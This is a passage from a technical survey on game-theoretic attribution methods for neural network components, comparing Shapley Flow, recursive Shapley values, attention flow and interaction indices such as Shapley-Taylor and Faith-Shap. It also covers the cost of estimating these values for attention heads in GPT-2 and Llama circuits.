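Path-specific effects add up to twice the total effect. The *degree of responsibility* depends on how many other things would have to change before a person's action made the difference, and it can change when the same situation is described in more detail. The recursive Shapley value avoids both problems, though not everyone will accept that Billy deserves half the blame. In a network, equal shares like those for the two throws make sense if the question is which heads can produce the behavior, but they are misleading if the question is which head produced it on this prompt.

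Over-counting can also occur in less contrived graphs. In a simulation, Singal and Michailidis changed both the race and the sex of a 40-year-old and traced the effect on the chance of a high income, which changed by 0.43. The path-specific effects added up to 0.54. The recursive values added up to exactly 0.43, with 0.39 assigned to the direct connections from race and sex, which Singal and Michailidis interpret as unfair treatment.

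### Where the two rules differ

With the recursive Shapley value, each connection is either on or off for a whole run. In Shapley Flow, a connection delivers a message at a particular moment, and may deliver several in one run as its sender's output changes. This difference can matter when a part receives messages from more than one source.

Suppose inputs X₁ and X₂ both change from 0 to 1 and feed a part M, which adds them. M feeds part B′, which turns on when M is at least 1, and part C′, which turns on when M is at least 2. The output is 1 only if B′ and C′ are both on.

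In Shapley Flow, the first input to send its message raises M to 1. This turns on B′ but not C′, so the output stays at 0. The second raises M to 2, which turns on C′ and changes the output. The message that changes the output always travels through C′, so the connection from M to C′ gets 1 and the connection from M to B′ gets 0. In the recursive game, turning off either of M's connections leaves the output at 0, so each gets 1/2.

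The recursive value seems more useful here. Cutting the connection from M to B′ would remove the behavior, yet Shapley Flow gives that connection zero credit. That zero depends on an intermediate stage, M = 1, that occurs in neither of the two runs being compared.

The two rules agree if every part before the output receives input from only one other part. Transformer heads read a residual stream that many earlier parts have written to, so the two rules could give different results there.

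In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both rules for assuming that only the sources contribute anything of their own. A person's education, for example, may depend partly on age, but it also varies for other reasons. Their method, DAG-SHAP, also treats connections as players but gives features such as education credit for this other variation.

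Their objection is weaker than it looks even for input data, because Wang, Wiens and Lundberg gave each variable its own noise source in their experiments. It hardly applies inside a network, because with fixed weights and no randomness, a head's output depends only on the prompt, and any difference between the two runs must start at the input.

### Shares across a cut

The main drawback of crediting connections is that the parts' shares no longer add up to the total. In the toy circuit, the shares of A, B and C are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 2, and the shares in a chain of thirty parts sum to 30. If a head has a share of 0.3, 30 percent of the score passes through it, but the same 30 percent may also pass through heads before and after it. Shares add up to the total only across a cut, so a researcher can divide the total among the name movers or among the heads that feed them, but not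 among both groups together.

For most questions about circuits, this seems an acceptable drawback. Someone who asks how much of the IOI behavior depends on the S-inhibition heads doesn't usually want the answer to be smaller just because the name movers are also included. A single ranking of all the heads is harder to defend, since early heads that everything passes through will tend to rank first.

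The number of paths is a more serious obstacle. If the graph of GPT-2 small contains its 144 attention heads, an input and an output, with a connection wherever one part could feed another, it has 9,793 connections. In each of the 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer, so there are 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. Shapley Flow can sample orders instead of averaging over all of them, but even one depth-first order has to send a message along every path. Adding the MLPs as parts would raise the number further.

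Singal and Michailidis faced the same growth, since an exact recursive value can require on the order of 2^(n²) terms for a graph with n parts. Their sampling method estimates the share of one connection by following every path that leads to it and randomly turning on or off the *sister edges*, the other connections that leave the parts on that path. They tested it on layered graphs where each part multiplies its inputs, so that they could derive the exact answers from symmetry. The estimates were accurate on average, and their variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples.

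Estimating one connection's share from 900 samples took about 90 seconds with three layers of seven parts. With five such layers it took about seven hours, because each sample then covers 2,401 paths and 64 combinations of connections on each path. Singal and Michailidis note that sampling the paths as well would make the computation manageable but the estimates noisier.

A researcher could also restrict the graph to a known circuit with a few dozen connections. The researcher would then have to fix the omitted connections on or off, and the shares would add up to only the difference that the remaining connections make.

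We found no application of Shapley Flow or the recursive Shapley value to a transformer circuit. Researchers who score connections in language models usually use methods that need less computation, such as edge attribution patching.

### Attention flow

An older method, *attention flow* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), treats a transformer as a network of pipes. Each pipe connects a token at one layer to a token at the next, and its capacity is the second token's attention weight on the first. A standard algorithm then finds the *maximum flow*, the most that can pass from the input tokens to the final layer without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

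Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) prove in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flows are Shapley values under certain conditions. The players are the tokens at a single layer, and a coalition's score is the total flow through its members. The algorithm computes the flow once, for the whole graph, so blocking a token removes that token's flow and leaves the others unchanged. Each token's marginal contribution therefore equals its flow, whichever tokens are already present, and so does its Shapley value.

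The players can't come from different layers, because the same flow would count once in each layer and the total would be too high. The parts of the toy circuit added up to 2 for the same reason.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In this game only single tokens have nonzero dividends, so the Shapley, Banzhaf, add-one-in and leave-one-out scores are all the same. The game is therefore a counterexample to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's own claim that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Any list of numbers is the Shapley value of some game, since one can define a coalition's score as the sum of its members' numbers, so showing that scores are Shapley values matters only if the game measures something of interest.

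*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem, which is that the maximum flow may not be unique. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. If we recompute the maximum flow for every coalition, each token achieves 0.5 alone and the two achieve 0.5 together, so they are redundant, like B and C, and their Shapley values are 1/4 each. A single run of the algorithm may instead send the whole 0.5 through the first token and nothing through the second. The proof holds if we compute the flow only once, but each coalition's score then depends on which maximum flow the algorithm finds.

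To address this, Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a coalition's score as the sum of its tokens' flows. Both tokens in the example then get 0.5, for a total of 1, although only 0.5 can pass. They call the link to the Shapley value trivial and judge the method by whether its explanations look meaningful.

Attention flow also differs from the games in which connections are on or off because it is computed from attention weights, which measure how much a head attends to each position but not what the head writes. For example, the negative name movers of the IOI circuit attend to "Alice" and lower its logit, yet their attention would add to the flow from "Alice". Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct.

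Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, account for the output by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which estimates how much the weight affects the predicted class. The players are again tokens. The simplest of their three value functions adds up one such number per token, so each token's Shapley value is its own number. They also set negative gradients to zero, which removes attention that lowers the prediction, including attention from suppressors like the negative name movers.

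## Measuring interactions between components

The rules so far all reduce a value function to one number per component or connection. A single number cannot show that the suppressor S helps when P is off and harms when P is on. An *interaction index* assigns values to pairs of components as well as single ones, and can extend to triples and larger groups.

### The second difference

The argument against efficiency used the interaction between two components i and j, given a coalition T that contains neither. It is also called their *second difference* in the context T:

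Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

It is positive where components i and j are synergistic and negative where they are redundant. If T is empty, it equals v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which is the pair's dividend.

Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal explain in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that this one comparison isn't enough, because two players may interact differently once others have joined. The toy circuit is an example.

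| Pair | Second difference, third head off | Second difference, third head on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | −1 |

B and C seem unrelated when A is off and fully redundant when A is on. The check on pairs of sycophancy heads was done only with all the other heads on.

Repeating the step gives a third difference, the change in two components' second difference when a third component is turned on. For the toy circuit it is −1, the dividend of ABC, whichever pair we start from. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a third difference of zero rules out only a simultaneous interaction among all three players, so pairs of them may still interact.

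### The Shapley interaction index

The *Shapley interaction index* averages a pair's second differences over all contexts. As in the Shapley value, every context size counts equally:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T), where the sum is over all sets T that contain neither i nor j.

Guillermo Owen proposed this index for pairs, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. For a single component, it equals the Shapley value. In the toy circuit, each pair has two contexts, both weighted 1/2, so AB and AC get +1/2 and BC gets −1/2.

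*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives the index from axioms. Versions of the linearity, symmetry and null player axioms for single players also apply to interactions, but many indices satisfy them. Only this index also satisfies the *recursive axiom*, which requires the interaction of i and j to equal i's Shapley value when j is always on, minus i's Shapley value when j is always off. In the toy circuit, B's Shapley value is 0 when C is always on, because B then adds nothing. When C is always off, A and B divide the score equally, so B's value is 1/2. The interaction of B and C is therefore 0 − 1/2 = −1/2.

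Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition about *partnerships*, groups whose members contribute nothing unless all of them are on. The index treats a partnership as a single player. If a researcher splits A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, that are both necessary, the interaction between them is 2/3, which was A's Shapley value before the split. The split still lowers B's Shapley value from 1/6 to 1/12.

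The index isn't efficient. The single heads already receive their Shapley values, which add up to 1, and the three pairs add another 1/2.

### Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) drops the recursive axiom to restore efficiency. The researcher chooses k, the size of the largest groups to report, and the values of all groups up to that size must add up to v(N) − v(∅). An axiom called *interaction distribution* then leaves only one index. When the network scores only if a whole group R is on, this axiom gives zero to every smaller group inside R that has fewer than k members. A group smaller than k therefore gets exactly its own dividend, and the dividends of all larger groups go to the groups of size k.

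For k = 2, each pair's index is its second difference in the context of the players that come before both, averaged over all orders of the players. A comes before both B and C in a third of the orders. The second difference of B and C is −1 in those orders and 0 in the others, so BC gets −1/3. AB and AC each get 2/3 by the same method. Single heads get their add-one-in scores, which are all 0, so the total across heads and pairs is 1.

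*The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang, 2023) writes both indices as ways of sharing out dividends. For a group of r components, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair in the group 1/(r − 1) of the group's dividend. The Shapley–Taylor index for k = 2 divides the dividend equally among the group's r(r − 1)/2 pairs. ABC has a dividend of −1, so it lowers each pair's score by 1/2 under the Shapley interaction index and by 1/3 under the Shapley–Taylor index.

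*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead chooses interaction values that best predict each coalition's score. The prediction for a coalition is the sum of the values of all the reported groups inside it. Faith-Shap minimizes the weighted squared error of these predictions, with weights that force an exact match for the empty and the full coalition. This best-fit requirement replaces the interaction distribution axiom. Again, only one index satisfies it together with linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and efficiency.

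| Index | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor (k = 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap (k = 2) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap's predictions for the toy circuit are off by 1/6 for every coalition except the empty and the full one. Shapley–Taylor predicts the single heads exactly but is off by 1/3 for each pair, so its total squared error is twice Faith-Shap's.

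Splitting each pair's value equally between its members turns either of the last two rows into the Shapley values, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This works for any game because if an index satisfies the group versions of Shapley's four axioms, the shares we get by splitting its values equally satisfy the original four, and only the Shapley value does that. These two indices therefore break the Shapley value into more detail, but they can't correct a share that was already misleading.

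Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor assigns too much value to the largest groups it reports. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the score, and friction between each pair subtracts 0.1, so all 11 together score 5.5.

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor (k = 2) | 0 | 0.1 |
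| Faith-Shap (k = 2) | 0.95 | −0.091 |

One would expect values near 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair, and only Faith-Shap comes close. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 because nobody achieves anything alone. The pairs then share the whole 5.5, so their values are positive, as if there were synergy rather than friction. The Shapley interaction index gives pairs zero because the strong synergy between the first two people, who make the task possible, cancels the redundancy in all other contexts.

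Shapley–Taylor suits chains of components better than Faith-Shap does. Suppose a chain has three parts and the score is 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each part 0. Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each part −1/6, although no part ever lowers the score. Shapley–Taylor therefore seems safer for interpreting a circuit, since Faith-Shap's negative values would wrongly suggest that the parts suppress the behavior. Faith-Shap seems better for predicting the scores of untested coalitions.

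### Reading the wiring from the signs

*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives the usual interpretation, in which a positive interaction resembles a minimum, where both parts must be present (an AND), and a negative one resembles a maximum, where either is enough (an OR). The signs of all three indices match the toy circuit's wiring. AB and AC are positive because a working path needs both of its heads, and BC is negative because either B or C is enough to complete a path with A.

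The sign of an interaction doesn't show whether two heads are connected, or in which direction. Heads D and E meet only at a later MLP, but their interaction is +1, the same as for two heads that form a chain.

A negative interaction can mean backup or suppression. B and C are an example of backup. If A is always on, they score 1 each and their interaction is −1, so the second head adds nothing once the first is on. P and S are an example of suppression. They score 1 and 0.4 alone, and their interaction is −0.8, so turning S on when P is already on lowers the score by 0.4. A reader needs the single scores as well as the interaction to tell the two cases apart.

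Pair values also shrink toward zero as the number of backups grows. With k backups behind A, two of them are redundant only when A is on and all the other backups are off, so their Shapley interaction is −1/(k(k − 1)), which is −1/2 for two backups and −1/110 for 11. A large set of interchangeable heads is therefore hard to detect from pair values. Reporting larger groups would help, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so methods such as ProxySPEX search for the few groups that matter.

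### The Myerson–Taylor index

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adds a communication graph to the Shapley–Taylor index. The resulting *Myerson–Taylor index* is the Shapley–Taylor index of Myerson's graph-restricted game. It equals the Myerson value when k = 1, and the Shapley–Taylor index of the original game when the graph is complete.

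Five axioms determine it uniquely. Linearity carries over unchanged, and interaction distribution now applies only to connected groups. The other three use the graph:

- *Component efficiency*: the values of all the groups inside a connected piece of the graph add up to what that piece achieves.
- *Restricted null player*: a player that adds only its own individual score to every connected coalition it joins has no interactions.
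- *Coalitional fairness*: if the score of a single connected coalition changes, all groups of the same size inside it gain or lose the same amount.

With the links A–B and A–C, the restriction doesn't change the toy circuit's scores, so AB and AC each keep their Shapley–Taylor value of 2/3, and BC keeps its value of −1/3. BC has a nonzero value even though B and C aren't directly linked, because A connects them.

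Like the Myerson value, the index fails when heads interact only at the readout. It assigns 0 to the pair D and E, which hides their synergy. If A is always on, it also assigns 0 to the pair B and C, which hides their redundancy. A pair index is supposed to detect these interactions, so using the graph does more harm here than it did to single shares.

Bui and colleagues tested the index on graph neural networks, with the nodes of the input graph as players. They looked for *motifs*, small connected patterns of nodes that drive the prediction. On two synthetic datasets with one planted motif per graph, they scored the overlap between the found and planted motifs from 0 to 1. With the same search procedure, Myerson–Taylor scored 0.86 and 0.83, and Shapley–Taylor scored 0.71 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the restriction helps when the answer is a connected pattern. GStarX had beaten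 SubgraphX in its inventors' tests, but here it scored 0.18 on the first dataset and SubgraphX scored 0.62, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the test.

The index also needs fewer model runs than Shapley–Taylor because it evaluates the model only on connected coalitions. This avoids many runs for a sparse molecular graph but very few for the nearly complete graph of a transformer.

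### The XOR theorem

Each of these indices gives a group one signed number. Aghilar and colleagues argue that such numbers can't separate unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Their proof uses three-way XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and treats the inputs as the players.

1. Inputs outside the coalition take random values, 0 or 1 with equal probability.
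2. If even one input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every coalition that lacks an input therefore scores 1/2.
3. The full coalition scores the true output, 0 or 1.
4. All single inputs and pairs therefore have dividends of zero, and the triple has a dividend of +1/2 or −1/2.

The theorem divides indices into two families. *Faithful* indices, which in this account include Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair zero, so the triple's effect disappears. *Projective* indices, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the effect over the pairs, giving each pair +1/4 or −1/4. A reader would take the same pair for an AND on some inputs and an OR on others.

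However, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give the pairs zero only if they also include triples (k = 3), and the triple then gets its full ±1/2. With k = 2, they distribute the triple's dividend over smaller sets, and each pair gets ±1/6 under Shapley–Taylor or ±1/4 under Faith-Shap. The effect is therefore missing from the results only if a researcher computes the triple's value and then leaves it out.

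The theorem therefore shows that a list of pair values can't represent a purely third-order effect. It doesn't show that signed numbers fail in general, and Aghilar and colleagues say it isn't a universal impossibility result. But purely third-order effects are common in circuits. For example, a chain of three necessary parts has a nonzero dividend only for the triple, so pair values for the simplified IOI circuit would also fail to represent its interaction.

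Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on XOR and report that their own scores were up to 411 times as large as the pair indices. This ratio doesn't measure accuracy. By the theorem's figures, it should be only 2 for the Shapley interaction index, because the synergy is 1/2 and the pair value is 1/4. The measured pair values were evidently far smaller than 1/4, perhaps because positive and negative values canceled when averaged over inputs. Faith-Shap and one of the projective indices had the same ratio, 411.88, although the theorem puts them in different families.

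### Unique, redundant and synergistic scores

As a replacement, Aghilar and colleagues give each component three scores, based on its marginal contributions in all contexts:

- *unique* = the smallest marginal contribution
- *redundant* = the add-one-in score minus the smallest marginal contribution
- *synergistic* = the largest marginal contribution minus the add-one-in score

The three scores add up to the largest marginal contribution. In the XOR example, with performance measured by squared error, each input gets (0, 0, 1/2). The scores also distinguish head S, a suppressor that gets (−0.4, 0.8, 0), from an idle head, which gets (0, 0, 0).

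These scores describe the toy circuit less well. A, B and C all get (0, 0, 1), because each adds nothing alone and 1 in its best context. The three parts of a chain get the same scores. The scores therefore can't distinguish A from B and C, which can replace each other, or a circuit with a backup from one without, whereas the sign of BC in a pair index can. They don't reflect the redundancy between B and C because they measure redundancy only as a drop below the add-one-in score, which is already 0 for B. If A is always on, B's scores change from fully synergistic to fully redundant, (0, 1, 0), although the network is the same.

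Aghilar and colleagues' version for pairs works better. It defines a pair's synergy as its largest positive second difference in any context, and its redundancy as the size of its most negative one. AB and AC then each have a synergy of 1, and BC has a redundancy of 1, which stays the same however many backups there are. However, one unusual context can determine a score, and a researcher who samples contexts may miss it. Averages of signed second differences are less sensitive to a single context, but their positive and negative terms can cancel out, so it seems best to report both the extremes and the averages.

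Aghilar and colleagues computed these scores for ten heads of the IOI circuit, where nobody knows the right answers. They also tested the scores on synthetic data with eight inputs whose roles they had chosen. Scores for single inputs correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.85 for synergy, but only 0.19 for redundancy. Scores for pairs correlated at 0.91 for synergy and 0.26 for redundancy. The redundancy scores may therefore be unreliable for finding backup heads.

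### Dividends computed from attention patterns

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes Harsanyi dividends for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama without ablating anything. The models process 500 school math problems, and Bouchaffra records which positions each head attends to most. A coalition's score is the joint *entropy* of its heads' records, which measures how much the records vary from problem to problem. The value of a pair is its *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's record reveals about the other's.

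These numbers show whether heads attend to related positions. Like attention flow, they leave out the heads' outputs, so they don't show whether the model needs both heads or whether one can replace the other. The study also compares only heads in the same layer, which can't receive each other's outputs.

Bouchaffra also reverses the sign of a pair's dividend. By the usual formula, the dividend in this game is minus the pair's mutual information, because two related records have less joint entropy than the sum of their separate entropies. With the sign reversed, a positive value means the pair shares information, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy. All the triples had negative values, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among three heads.

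The sample may be too small to support that conclusion. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads had a value of about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. This is the highest entropy possible with 500 problems, and a head reaches it when its record is different for every problem. Any two such heads have a mutual information of 6.215 regardless of what they compute, and any three have a triple value of −6.215. One triple in GPT-2 had a value of −5.403, which would result if two of its heads had a different record for every problem and the third had an entropy of 5.403.

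Bouchaffra also used the pair values to prune GPT-2. A head's importance was its entropy plus half its mutual information with each of the other heads in its layer. Removing the least important 20 percent of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing the same number at random raised it to about 38. When fewer than about 12 percent of heads were removed, though, random choices sometimes did better. The rule gives mutual information the opposite of its usual sign, so sharing information raises a head's importance instead of lowering it. As a result, the rule tends to keep heads whose attention patterns overlap and to remove the distinctive ones.

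## What the values cost to compute

Bouchaffra's dividends need no ablation, but any value that reflects how components affect the output requires coalition scores. Each score requires one run of the network, meaning a pass over all the prompts in the study.

Scoring every coalition of n components takes 2ⁿ runs. Aghilar and colleagues needed only 1,024 runs for ten heads, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would take 67,108,864, and scoring every coalition of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small is infeasible. Shapley values, Banzhaf values and interaction indices can all be calculated from the same scores with almost no extra computation, so a researcher with ten or fifteen components can run the experiment first and choose among them later.

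### Sampling random orders

For larger games, the usual method is to sample some of the n! orders instead of averaging over all of them. One order of n components takes n + 1 runs and gives one sample of each component's marginal contribution. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains that each score serves as both the "after" of one component and the "before" of the next. The empty and full coalitions appear in every order, so each further order needs only n − 1 new runs.

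The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the toy circuit, B adds 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the others. B's true value is therefore 0.167, and its estimate would have a standard error of 0.012 after 1,000 orders, the number that Dixit and colleagues used for Mixtral.

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derived guarantees that hold for any finite number of orders. If a component's marginal contributions span a range r, its error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

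m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders. If we know the variance σ² of the contributions instead, σ²/(δε²) orders are enough. An earlier guarantee relied on the central limit theorem, which is exact only for infinitely many samples.

*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses 2n/δ in place of 2/δ to bound the error for all n components at once. The number of orders then grows only with the logarithm of n, but each order also takes more runs as n grows. If the score is accuracy, a head can change it by anything from −1 to 1. Estimating the values of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence then takes 6,927 orders, or about 990,000 runs.

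That figure covers the worst case. If a head's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, sampling 100 orders reduces the standard error to 0.005, which takes about 14,300 runs. Maleki and colleagues also propose *stratified sampling*, which samples each coalition size separately and works best when contributions to coalitions of the same size are similar. Stratified sampling should suit networks like Inception-v3 for the same reason that Ghorbani and Zou's early stopping does.

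Banzhaf values allow a simpler method, which draws coalitions by flipping a coin for each component. To estimate the value of component i, it subtracts the average score of the coalitions without i from the average score of those with it. Every run therefore helps estimate the value of every component. Wang and Jia introduced this *maximum sample reuse*, and later researchers extended it to Shapley values and interactions. But the method compares whole scores instead of differences between neighboring coalitions, so its variance grows with the square of the scores.

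### What restrictions save

Restricting the order in which parts join can greatly reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate. If GPT-2 small's heads join layer by layer, every coalition consists of some complete layers and part of the next one. There are only 49,141 such coalitions, so a researcher could compute the upstream-first values of all 144 heads exactly.

A sparser circuit diagram permits more orders and therefore more coalitions. It also makes sampling harder, because repeatedly picking at random among the components free to join doesn't make all permitted orders equally likely. For example, if head A must join before head B and head C can join at any time, there are three permitted orders, but this procedure produces the one that starts with C half the time instead of a third.

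Grouping reduces the computation even more on a small circuit. The Owen value requires only the coalitions in which at most one group is partly included. With the IOI circuit's seven classes as groups, there are 19,200 such coalitions, compared with 67 million without grouping. Computing only the class totals requires 128. With GPT-2 small's layers as groups, the Owen value requires about 101 million coalitions, so sampling would still be necessary.

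Computing totals for 12 groups instead of values for 144 players saves work mostly because each order has 12 steps instead of 144. It also takes fewer orders, but only 29 percent fewer by the bound above. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), which is about paying contributors to a jointly trained model, emphasizes this smaller saving: the number of orders needed for group totals grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, not of players.

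Like the Myerson–Taylor index, the Myerson value requires one run per connected coalition, which saves runs only if the graph is sparse. If 144 heads formed a single chain, 10,440 runs would be enough.

Sampling the Myerson value can take more work than sampling the Shapley value. A disconnected coalition requires one run for each of its pieces, unless their scores are already stored. A player's contributions can also vary over a wider range in the restricted game. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* gives an example with five players in a star, where a coalition's score is the square of its size. The central player adds between 1 and 9 in the original game but up to 21 in the restricted one, because it can join four isolated players into one piece. The range grows from 8 to 20, so the bound requires 6.25 times as many orders.

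The paper compares three ways to estimate the Myerson value:

- Sample random orders, as for the Shapley value.
- Compute contributions to the smallest and largest coalitions exactly, and sample the rest.
- Draw coalitions at random and use only the connected ones.

In tests with 15 players, the mixed method had the smallest errors, and sampling connected coalitions did worst even with equal computing time. In its simplest form, the mixed method computes the add-one-in and leave-one-out contributions exactly, which takes 290 runs for 144 heads. It then needs 25 percent fewer orders with 15 players, but only 3 percent fewer with 144. The paper's sample bounds are too optimistic because they divide by the number of samples twice.

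*TN-SHAP-G* replaces most of the runs with a fitted model called a *tensor network*. Each node of the graph has a small table of numbers, with one index for whether the node is on and one for each link to a neighbor. Multiplying the tables and summing over the links predicts the score of any coalition. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, 50 runs were enough to get Shapley values close to the exact ones (cosine similarity above 0.95), compared with 500 for random orders.

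For the Myerson values of a 13-atom molecule, the fitted model took 0.66 seconds and exact computation took 89.3 seconds. These times seem to exclude training. In a comparison that included it, TN-SHAP-G took 197.8 seconds to explain a molecule once, while an exact method for graph neural networks took 11.6 seconds. TN-SHAP-G became faster only somewhere between 20 and 50 queries of the same molecule.

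Each run of a language model takes a lot of compute, so reducing the number of runs would justify some training time. But the tables grow exponentially with the number of links. A head linked to all 132 heads in other layers would need a table with at least 2¹³³ entries, so the method requires a sparse circuit diagram. The method also fit less well on a transformer whose nodes all attend to one another, where it explained 52 percent of the variance in scores instead of more than 90 percent.

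### Fitting trees to random ablations

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fit a model that doesn't need a graph. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw random coalitions, with each component on half the time, and run the network on each.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the scores. These are many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Every branch of a tree asks whether some component is on.
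3. Convert the trees into *Fourier coefficients*, one per group of components, and keep the largest.
4. If it improves the fit, re-estimate those coefficients directly from the scores.

The Fourier coefficient of a group T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), summed over all coalitions S.

The coefficient F(T) resembles a Harsanyi dividend but compares scores across all coalitions, not only those inside T. Short formulas convert these coefficients into other values. Component i's Banzhaf value is −2F({i}). Its Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(S)/|S| over all groups S that contain i and have an odd number of members.

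A single tree with four leaves reproduces the toy circuit exactly by checking A, then B, then C. The coefficients are −3/8 for A, −1/8 for B and for C, 1/8 for AB and AC, −1/8 for BC, and 1/8 for ABC. A's Banzhaf value is therefore 3/4. Its Shapley value is 3/4 − 1/12 = 2/3, where the 1/12 comes from the ABC coefficient.

The method relies on important groups having important subgroups, because a tree builds up a group one member at a time. In a chain of three necessary parts, every group has a coefficient of 1/8 or −1/8, so the assumption holds. In three-way XOR, only the triple has a nonzero coefficient (apart from the empty set), so a tree's first split, which uses one part, does not improve its predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on such functions. With words and image patches as players, more than 80 percent of the expected subgroups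 were present, and the method needed about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, SPEX.

They also applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. The score was accuracy on 231 multiple-choice questions on US history, 120 for measuring coalitions and 111 for testing. They studied three games of 96 heads each, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, and kept all the other heads on. They set the output of ablated heads to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate, doubling them when half were off.

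The experiment ran 5,000 random coalitions for each game, which took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU at 1.7 seconds per run. At that speed, running every coalition of a 26-head circuit would take 3.6 years. ProxySPEX then used its fitted model to choose which heads to keep, for three different numbers of heads. It was compared with the LASSO, a linear model that sets small coefficients to zero, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy for all three numbers of heads in all three groups of layers. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted model in later layers.

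Apart from the penalty, the LASSO's slopes estimate the Banzhaf values, so the comparison suggests that approximate Banzhaf values are a worse guide to pruning than a model that includes interactions. The finding about layers is less certain because scaling up the remaining heads makes heads in the same layer interact even if they otherwise wouldn't, although this alone doesn't explain why such interactions increased with depth.

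Butler and colleagues report no Shapley or Banzhaf values for single heads, but their samples would support Banzhaf values better than Shapley values. With 96 heads, nearly all random coalitions contain between 28 and 68 heads, while the Shapley value weights all sizes equally. Shapley values computed from the trees would therefore depend heavily on predictions for sizes with few or no samples. One could reduce this dependence by sampling more very small and very large coalitions, which *ShapleyOG* (2026) lists as a common practice among current estimators.

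A fitted model also has errors. Because the Shapley value is additive, a component's value equals its value in the fitted game plus its value in the game formed by the errors. Regression MSR computes the first value exactly from trees and estimates the second by maximum sample reuse. *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes Regression MSR as the state of the art for single players.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to groups in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes interactions directly from the leaves of the trees, without Fourier coefficients, so it can use deeper trees. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction for leftover errors helped with single players but could increase the error for larger groups, because its variance grows with a power of the number of players. They recommend the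 correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, so a study of 96 heads would usually have to estimate interactions from the trees alone.

### The multilinear extension

Gradients promise much larger savings, since one backward pass through a network gives the slope of the score with respect to every component. Their connection to cooperative games goes through the *multilinear extension*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. It lets each component be on with some probability between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and returns the expected score. For the toy circuit, with probabilities a, b and c, it is

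f(a, b, c) = ab + ac − abc.

The terms are the Harsanyi dividends, each multiplied by the probability that its whole group is on. The slopes are

- for A: b + c − bc
- for B: a − ac
- for C: a − ab

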